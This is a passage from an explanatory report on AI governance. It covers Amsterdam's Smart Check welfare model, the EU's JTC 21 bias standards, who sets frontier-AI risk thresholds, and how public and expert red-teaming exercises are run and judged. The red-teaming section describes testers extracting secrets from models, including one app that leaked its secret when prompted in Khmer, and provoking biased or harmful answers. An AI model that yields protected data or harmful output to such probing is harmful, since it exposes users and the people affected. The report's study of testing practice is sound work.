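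The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Political accountability therefore ended the project after the Participation Council's advice had failed to, but by then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and had tried the model on real applicants.

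The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision. Amsterdam had in effect accepted its caseworkers' bias when it rejected the model's, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Neither finding surprised Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, since recipients had always said that the existing process discriminated. In September 2025, the register entry still described the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

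Two months after the pilot ended, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members, which, like the old Council, can only advise. The old Council nominated its own new members, but the executive chose the successor's first members, and former Council members may not join. The city promised more support, such as help with writing advice and understanding policy.

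### Who writes the standards on bias

Amsterdam chose its own definition of fairness because nothing required it to use a particular one, but technical standards could change that. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

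The draft standard prEN 18283 covers how to assess and reduce bias in datasets and models. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes its subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) similarly describes it as addressing bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. If the final text keeps this scope, the standard will set out how companies should find and treat unwanted bias, but companies will largely decide which bias is unwanted, within the limits of discrimination law. The drafters were also short of expertise at one point. Davenport, who convened the working group, marked the part on measures of bias "help welcomed" in slides on the draft, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

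JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025. Experts usually join through their national standards body, and those bodies hold the votes. Civil society takes part through organisations such as ETUC, the European trade union confederation, and ANEC, which represents consumers. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), people from these two organisations chair the committee's task group on inclusiveness. But in a presentation published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC said it can influence votes only through the national bodies and does not have 34 experts to send to them. It also has a formal right to give an opinion, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, so people outside it cannot easily comment before the public enquiry, when national bodies collect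 comments and vote.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up several delayed drafts, including the one on bias, by giving them to small groups of experts. They also decided to skip the final vote on any draft that passes its enquiry, so comments made during the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary and said the enquiry remains open to everyone. The committee aimed to have the bias draft ready for the Commission by 15 June 2026, before the enquiry. In July the Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development.

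Another JTC 21 standard, on quality management, has got further. National bodies voted it down in January 2026 and submitted 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and in October it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

### For and against leaving it to experts

The conflict between measures is one reason to involve experts. A public meeting could easily demand equal false positive rates, equally reliable flags and equal detection, and only someone who knows the equation could explain that no real system will provide all three. Common definitions also make it harder for a company to pick whichever measure makes its product look best. The failed vote in January suggests that the national bodies do more than approve what the drafters send them.

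Critics reply that experts are deciding more than technical questions. Claes-Mikael Ståhl of ETUC argues in *Democracy must set the standard* that societies need to separate technical issues from political ones, and that unions have far fewer resources for this work than companies do. ETUC has an interest in this argument and sponsored the article, but its complaint about resources is plausible, since a company can treat the cost of sending an expert as an investment. The law firm CMS reports another criticism, that smaller drafting groups and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026, after a complaint about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21, the ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are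 made. A reform the Commission proposed in October would make it easier for smaller firms to take part and cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Small firms may have different interests from large ones, but they do not represent the people a system flags.

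More seats for unions and consumers would have limited effect if the standard lets companies choose which biases are acceptable. Experts could instead write a standard that requires a developer to publish its results on several measures and for several groups, and to state which gaps it accepts. A legislature, a regulator or a city council could then overrule the developer. Amsterdam shows why publication matters. The city never checked whether Smart Check was biased against parents, and this became known only because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests.

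## Who sets the level of risk that is acceptable?

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide for themselves how much risk of a disaster is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators publish limits on risk. Experts who answered a survey on AI limits tended to reject letting either companies or governments alone set them, and preferred panels that also include the people at risk.

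### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, beyond which somebody has to act. For example, an AI company might promise that its model will add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyber attack costing over $1 billion. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers safeguards. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once its model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.

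Testers can check a model's ability by giving it a network to attack. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many criminals would attempt such attacks, how often the attacks would succeed and how well the targets would defend themselves. There are few past incidents to learn from. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend setting limits on both risk and capability. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Day to day, it would rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would treat them as one consideration among several, not as a strict rule.

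Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this approach to cyber attacks. For each type of attack, they compare the expected yearly damage with and without the model:

**added harm = (attempts × success rate × damage per success) with AI − (the same product) without AI**

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without AI, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. With a new model, they attempt 1,500 attacks and 3 percent succeed. The 45 successes cost $225 million, so the model adds $125 million in damage. If restricting the model to vetted customers cut the added damage to a fifth, the model would add $25 million. A company that limits added damage to $100 million a year could then release the model to vetted customers but not to everyone. Better evidence could improve all of these estimates, but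 somebody still has to choose the limit.

Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number at all.

Setting a capability threshold involves the same choice, but it is harder to see. OpenAI's main cyber threshold applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once wrote that it did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold. In February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it still runs the tests.

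Tests of a model's abilities also miss some kinds of harm altogether. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives risks to fundamental rights as an example.

### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

According to Koessler and colleagues, under American aviation guidance from 1988, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

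Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for each kind of risk. A risk above the higher level is "unacceptable", and one below the lower level is "broadly acceptable". The figures below come from ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
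| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents at a site killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Koessler and colleagues give the limits for the public "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat this, but the regulator's document expresses the limits as one person's risk of death per year. A limit per plant would let someone who lives near two plants face twice the risk that a limit per person would allow.

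Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. The numerical framework has no legal status, and inspectors use it to decide where to focus. An old plant may keep running above the "unacceptable" level if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. ONR then expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and without one it considers closing the plant or restricting its work.

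How much risk a limit allows also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gases and the blast from rocket launches. They replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. An AI company that applied a limit of 30 in a million separately to each of ten types of attack would be accepting up to ten times as much risk as one that applied it to all ten together.

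### How Britain published its nuclear limits

The British limits grew out of a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Its chairman, Frank Layfield, wrote in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people lacked the information to form an opinion. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then licensed nuclear plants, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

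The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for general readers. Many experts had thought risk figures were too difficult for the public, or that discussing them would only provoke objections. The document explained them anyway, comparing a chance of one in a million to picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. It said that final judgments about whether a risk is tolerable are "not matters for experts alone". The body overseeing the HSE invited comments and published all of them, a second public inquiry examined the document, and a revised edition followed in 1992.

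This was consultation, because the authorities could have ignored the comments. But people could see the proposed limits, compare them with familiar dangers and object before the revision. The document also distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

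### Ways to justify a number

Regulators can judge what is acceptable by looking at the risks people already take. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, or roughly 1 person in 10,000, yet people kept using the roads. This risk is of the same order as the nuclear limit for members of the public. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while a person killed with a weapon that a chatbot helped design did not choose the risk. HSE noted that people demand far lower levels for risks that others impose on them.

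They can also ask people directly, through surveys, consultations or assemblies. People can then consider whether a risk is voluntary, who benefits and how much they dread the type of harm. But their answers may depend heavily on the wording, as answers to the Moral Machine did. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which is a reason to explain the numbers first, as the British document did.

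Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year. But the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company could therefore choose a limit 100,000 times as permissive as the strictest and still truthfully say that it was following an established industry.

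Cost-benefit analysis makes the trade-off explicit. International shipping regulators followed aviation's example and worked out how much benefit has to accompany each expected death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may help many people who never pay the developer. Revenue also doesn't show who gets the benefits and who faces the danger. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby for the benefit of people further away. A regulator also can't work out from a company's accounts how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless delay.

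These methods can support very different limits, so choosing a method is a value judgment. If a developer publishes only its final capability thresholds, outsiders cannot tell which method it used, or whether it used one.

### What AI companies have put in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it identifies, limits and accepts severe risks. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

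None of the companies documented a process for deciding how much risk it would tolerate. Nearly all scored 0 percent on seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

Some companies state how much harm would be too much, but not what probability of that harm they would accept. For xAI, that means more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company says whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such harm or only one in a million.

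Lawmakers have already influenced one part of the limit, which is how severe the harm must be. In California and New York law, catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework uses much the same figures.

Another weakness is the use of "marginal risk", which is a model's danger measured against a baseline such as a competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate. This is sensible in that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the baseline can rise with each release. If five releases in a row each raise the chance of an attack by 10 percent compared with the one before, the chance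 rises by 61 percent overall. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could grow unnoticed in this way.

The SaferAI scores measure what companies have written, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that broke its written promises could score well. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The reviewers took their standards from industries with decades of experience, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards.

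The review covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues compared the new policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026 and still found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Outsiders also had trouble checking whether a model had crossed a threshold, because companies often relied on private tests.

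### What 166 experts thought

In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD's AI policy network (OECD.AI), the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts who should set thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 166 people to 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

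| Who should set thresholds? | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels described in the survey would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Participants agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (+1.54). They also thought companies might play down risks to stay below a limit (+1.44). These worries help explain why the statement that thresholds should be left to companies was the least popular of the 98.

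Participants wanted input from researchers most (+1.43), followed by civil society (+1.28), international organisations (+1.19), AI companies (+1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (+1.04). They were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (+0.66). Some worried that lay people, including those most affected, know too little about the technology to contribute much, though technical knowledge matters less for choosing a limit than for estimating a risk.

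The experts had no clear favourite among the ways to justify a risk threshold. They moderately supported expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59), and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). They were also neutral about forbidding the release of any model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable.

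The sample does not represent AI experts in general, let alone the public. The organisers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD.AI network and the rest AI researchers from outside it. Fewer than 130 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. About two thirds of those who gave their location were in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and only about a fifth worked in the private sector. The organisers also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have encouraged people to assume they were.

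Anyone could respond to a separate online consultation, but only 45 people did, and at least three of them had also taken the expert survey. Twelve respondents stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed the importance of consulting the public.

People who agreed with the statement supporting panels may still have disagreed about how many seats companies should have, whether the panel should vote or seek consensus, and who should appoint its members. The description would fit a panel on which companies held half the seats or a tenth of them.

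### Limits in Europe and the United States in 2026

The EU requires companies to write down their criteria, but leaves much of the content to them. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define when they consider each systemic risk acceptable, normally through measurable tiers based on model capabilities. They must justify these tiers, allow a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question the reasoning.

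On 5 November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic, which judges its own risk threshold, had understated the acceleration of its AI R&D in its August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

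Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic said it had based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing does not prove that METR's report prompted the statement. Anthropic had written the threshold and decided when it was met. It had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outside evaluators with access to a company's data can therefore correct its account but cannot change its threshold.

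On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

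Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that measuring capability by perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score.

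The two sides mainly disagree about how to measure ability. Perplexity is also less directly related to harm than a test of whether a model can help make a weapon. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar concern about limits based on the computing power used in training, and would use those limits only to pick out models for closer examination. Even with a better measure, the proposal would leave the companies to agree on the limits among themselves. Such an agreement could stop one company from lowering its standards to keep up with another, but it would not by itself give the public a say.

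*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress that would give the government more power. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials would have to decide what is safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

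A power to block dangerous models still requires somebody to define "dangerous". If a law leaves that to officials, they will have to decide how to measure risk and what threshold to set, as companies do now, though companies and voters can challenge the officials' decisions through courts and elections.

### What citizens' panels have concluded

Citizens who have deliberated about AI have said more about who should govern it than about how much risk to accept. In 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. The panel, a small group of ordinary people, followed the debates and then called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens and affected groups as well as governments and companies. It also called for a British system that gives citizens a central role in decisions.

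Neither recommendation gives developers a numerical limit, but the panel was not asked to choose one, and citizens might be able to if asked. An assembly choosing between a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and one in a million would need something like Britain's 1988 document, with comparisons, expected benefits and an honest account of how uncertain the estimates are. If it still refused to name a figure, it could say which harms it considers intolerable whatever the benefit, and leave a regulator to turn that into a limit.

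### Companies, governments and mixed panels

Companies know most about what their models can do and how people use them. Governments know more about who might misuse a model and how well a country could cope, because they have intelligence agencies. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that both should contribute to the risk estimates.

Companies benefit from loose risk limits. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for them to decide later that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. But it also gives them a reason to produce low estimates of the risk, so someone independent has to check those estimates. Schuett and colleagues found the most support for giving this job to accredited third parties (+1.28).

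Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Regulators can make a limit binding, and they answer to politicians whom citizens can replace. But a government that hopes AI will bring economic growth or military advantage has reason to prefer a loose limit. It may also lack the staff to check a company's calculations.

A mixed panel can bring these interests into the open, but it needs a link to someone who can enforce its decisions. British nuclear safety had such an arrangement. The Health and Safety Commission had a chairman appointed by a minister and nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. It oversaw safety policy and appointed the three people who ran the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but by law it could not tell the HSE what to do about any particular licence. Employers therefore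 had a say in general policy but could not use their seats to get a plant approved.

AI could have a similar division of work. After a public consultation, a panel including affected people would propose limits on the probability and severity of harm, and a legislature or regulator would make them binding. Companies would work out the matching capability thresholds, and independent assessors would check them. This would be slower than letting companies set their own limits, and the first numbers would rest on weak evidence. But companies already release models on the same weak evidence, and this arrangement would stop them from choosing how much uncertainty other people bear.

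The harder problem is that an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, so they can identify the people whose safety is at stake. Participants in the survey wanted AI thresholds to be internationally harmonised (+1.14). Until governments agree on common thresholds, an American limit will also determine how much risk people in other countries bear.

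## Who takes part in red-teaming, and who decides what counts as a failure?

Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is one way to check whether the model stays within limits on harm. The US military gave the technique its name, and computer security experts adopted it to find weaknesses before criminals did. AI companies now cite it as evidence that they act responsibly, and since 2023 several exercises have let outsiders take part.

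Each exercise involves five decisions:

- which harms to look for
- who probes the model
- what counts as a failure
- who sees the results
- what the developer must fix before release

Inviting outsiders to probe a model does not by itself give them a say in what to look for, what counts as a failure, who sees the findings or whether the model is released. Suppose a company asks 500 nurses to test a medical chatbot, and they find that it tells people with chest pain to lie down and rest. The company may have asked them to look only for insulting language. It may classify the answer as unhelpful but not unsafe, keep the finding to itself and release the chatbot anyway.

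Developers usually choose which harms to test for themselves. OpenAI wrote that it tested GPT-4 by "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting from there. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own engineers and other employees to recognise harmful posts. Those companies often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

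### Public testing at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the suppliers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Mislove's White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), called it the first public assessment of its kind. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks ranged from extracting secrets to provoking misinformation, and the organisers made them simple enough for people who could not program, including children.

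Three organisations, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran the event and based it on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles, so the companies did not choose the harms alone. But the companies kept some influence over the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' report, which people from Cohere and Google helped write and which all the partners, including the companies, received before publication. The data cover more than 17,000 conversations but do not identify which company's model produced which answer. Some models had little safety training and others had extra filters, so a ranking would have been unfair. But without names, the public could not press any particular company to fix problems. The organisers suggested that companies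 use the data to test their models, but their summary does not mention any change a company made.

According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the AI Village ran a second challenge in 2024, in which contestants looked for major flaws in a model instead of one-off tricks. The challenge offered a grand prize for the best single submission.

### Singapore's tests for cultural bias

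Singapore gave its testers more say over which harms to look for. In late 2024 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

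According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the organisers began with a list of categories that drew on an American benchmark. The experts gave examples and voted on the three worst problems in their own countries. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The organisers then settled on five categories: gender, geography and national identity, race and religion, social class, and an open category for local concerns such as caste.

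The testers wrote ordinary requests and avoided tricks. One asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matched local stereotypes.

Trained annotators, not the testers, had the final say on what counted as bias. At the in-person event, testers flagged 2,209 answers, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In the English part, people affiliated with IMDA accepted 408 of 829 (49 percent). In the regional languages, annotators who knew the language accepted 927 of 1,380 (67 percent). IMDA takes the difference as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English. That is plausible, but different people judged the two sets, which may explain some of the gap. The percentages also measure how often annotators agreed with testers,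 not how often the models gave biased answers.

Testers' judgments were sometimes questionable. When a user asked where a man from the Indian state of Bihar might find a partner, the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester objected that this left out other regions, but IMDA points out that many people there look for a partner from a similar background. Annotators found it hard to label such answers "harmful" or "not harmful", and some would have preferred a scale.

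Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* describes the results as a way to urge developers to act. Although IMDA is a regulator, it only made recommendations to developers and announced plans for a benchmark. Its report describes no changes to the four models.

A second Singapore challenge left less room for argument about failure because the organisers had decided in advance what the apps should protect. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, and the organisers counted an attempt as successful if the tester obtained the secret. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports in its initial findings that one app resisted a tester's attempts in English for more than an hour but revealed the secret immediately in Khmer.

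### Matching testers to the groups concerned

Researchers at Google asked members of the groups that a model might insult to judge its responses. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program assigned each tester a rule to make the model break, a type of use to imitate and a level of aggression. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also assigned a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

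Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters normally belonged to the targeted group, and medical professionals judged medical answers. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

To test whether matching mattered, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the conversations about particular groups. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper gives two figures for outsiders on both rules combined, 30 and 39 percent, so the overall gap is uncertain. Group members more often objected to indirect insults and "positive" stereotypes,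 while outsiders were more likely to excuse a model that had added a disclaimer.

But members of a group were no better than outsiders at getting the model to attack that group. In this study, who judged the answers mattered more than who probed the model. A company that recruits diverse testers but has its own staff judge the answers may therefore lose much of the benefit.

Google took the rules from its own safety policy. Raters disagreed about whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it, and whether a model is at fault if a user tricks it. They could argue about what the rules meant but not change them. The paper reports no changes to the model.

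Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of three red-teaming exercises with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. Software sorted samples of about 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups. The shares below come from their counts for six of these groups.

| Topic | Flagged by users | DEF CON | STAR | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
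| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Nearly a third of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, which testers rarely tested. However many people take part, a red-teaming exercise mostly finds the kinds of failure its instructions and incentives lead them to look for. Testing only what users complain about would miss failures too, because someone who gets help with a crime will probably not flag the answer, and the victim never sees it.

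### The charge of security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON and others by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three of the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often difficult to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems adequately.

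The time testers had also affected what they found. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task and concentrated on harms they could provoke quickly. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

Feffer and colleagues also see a problem with who has the power to block a release. A company's own team may never recommend blocking one because of a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it relied on its own tests and standards.

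Red-teaming can still be useful despite these criticisms. Feffer and colleagues found that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on what companies had published, so some companies may have done more in private. They object mainly to vague exercises that don't specify what the testers are looking for, how much risk is acceptable and who must fix the problems found.

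They also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with harms they consider undisputed, such as leaking private information. They think researchers have spent too much effort on the disputed harms. But outside judgment matters most for those harms, because a company cannot settle the dispute by measuring more carefully.

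Other critics want red-teaming to cover more than the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers concentrate on technical flaws, whereas the older military practice questioned whole plans. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, found that the public could evaluate systems companies had already built but could not shape those still in development. The events were still useful for teaching people how AI can fail.

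### The work and distress of testers

Red-teamers' employment conditions affect what they can say. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and online safety. Companies sometimes give such experts computing credits or prestige instead of money. Anthropic once hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and to judge its answers. Some companies are now moving the work to contractors, often abroad, where workers may have less protection.

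Red-teaming can be distressing. A tester may have to ask what a sex trafficker or a racist would ask, then read the answer. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. There is little research on red-teamers themselves, so this concern rests partly on studies of content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) adds that the hazards probably vary with working conditions.

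Companies can offer breaks, warnings and the right to refuse a topic, as Google did for STAR. Google also paid testers at least a living wage for their time. But matching testers to groups has a drawback, because the people best placed to recognise an insult are also the people it is aimed at. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. Counselling may not solve the problem either, because stigma may keep people from using it. Nobody used the therapists on call at the DEF CON event, which the organisers took as a sign of safety.

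Automated testing could spare people some of this work. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that it can fully replace human judgment, and fear that companies using it would give even less attention to the remaining testers.

### Why experts test some dangers in private

It makes sense to have a small group of experts test for some dangers. A conference visitor can recognise an insult but probably cannot tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Publishing instructions that do work could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic withheld the details of its national security tests of Claude 2 for this kind of reason, and even the DEF CON organisers accept that security sometimes requires closed testing.

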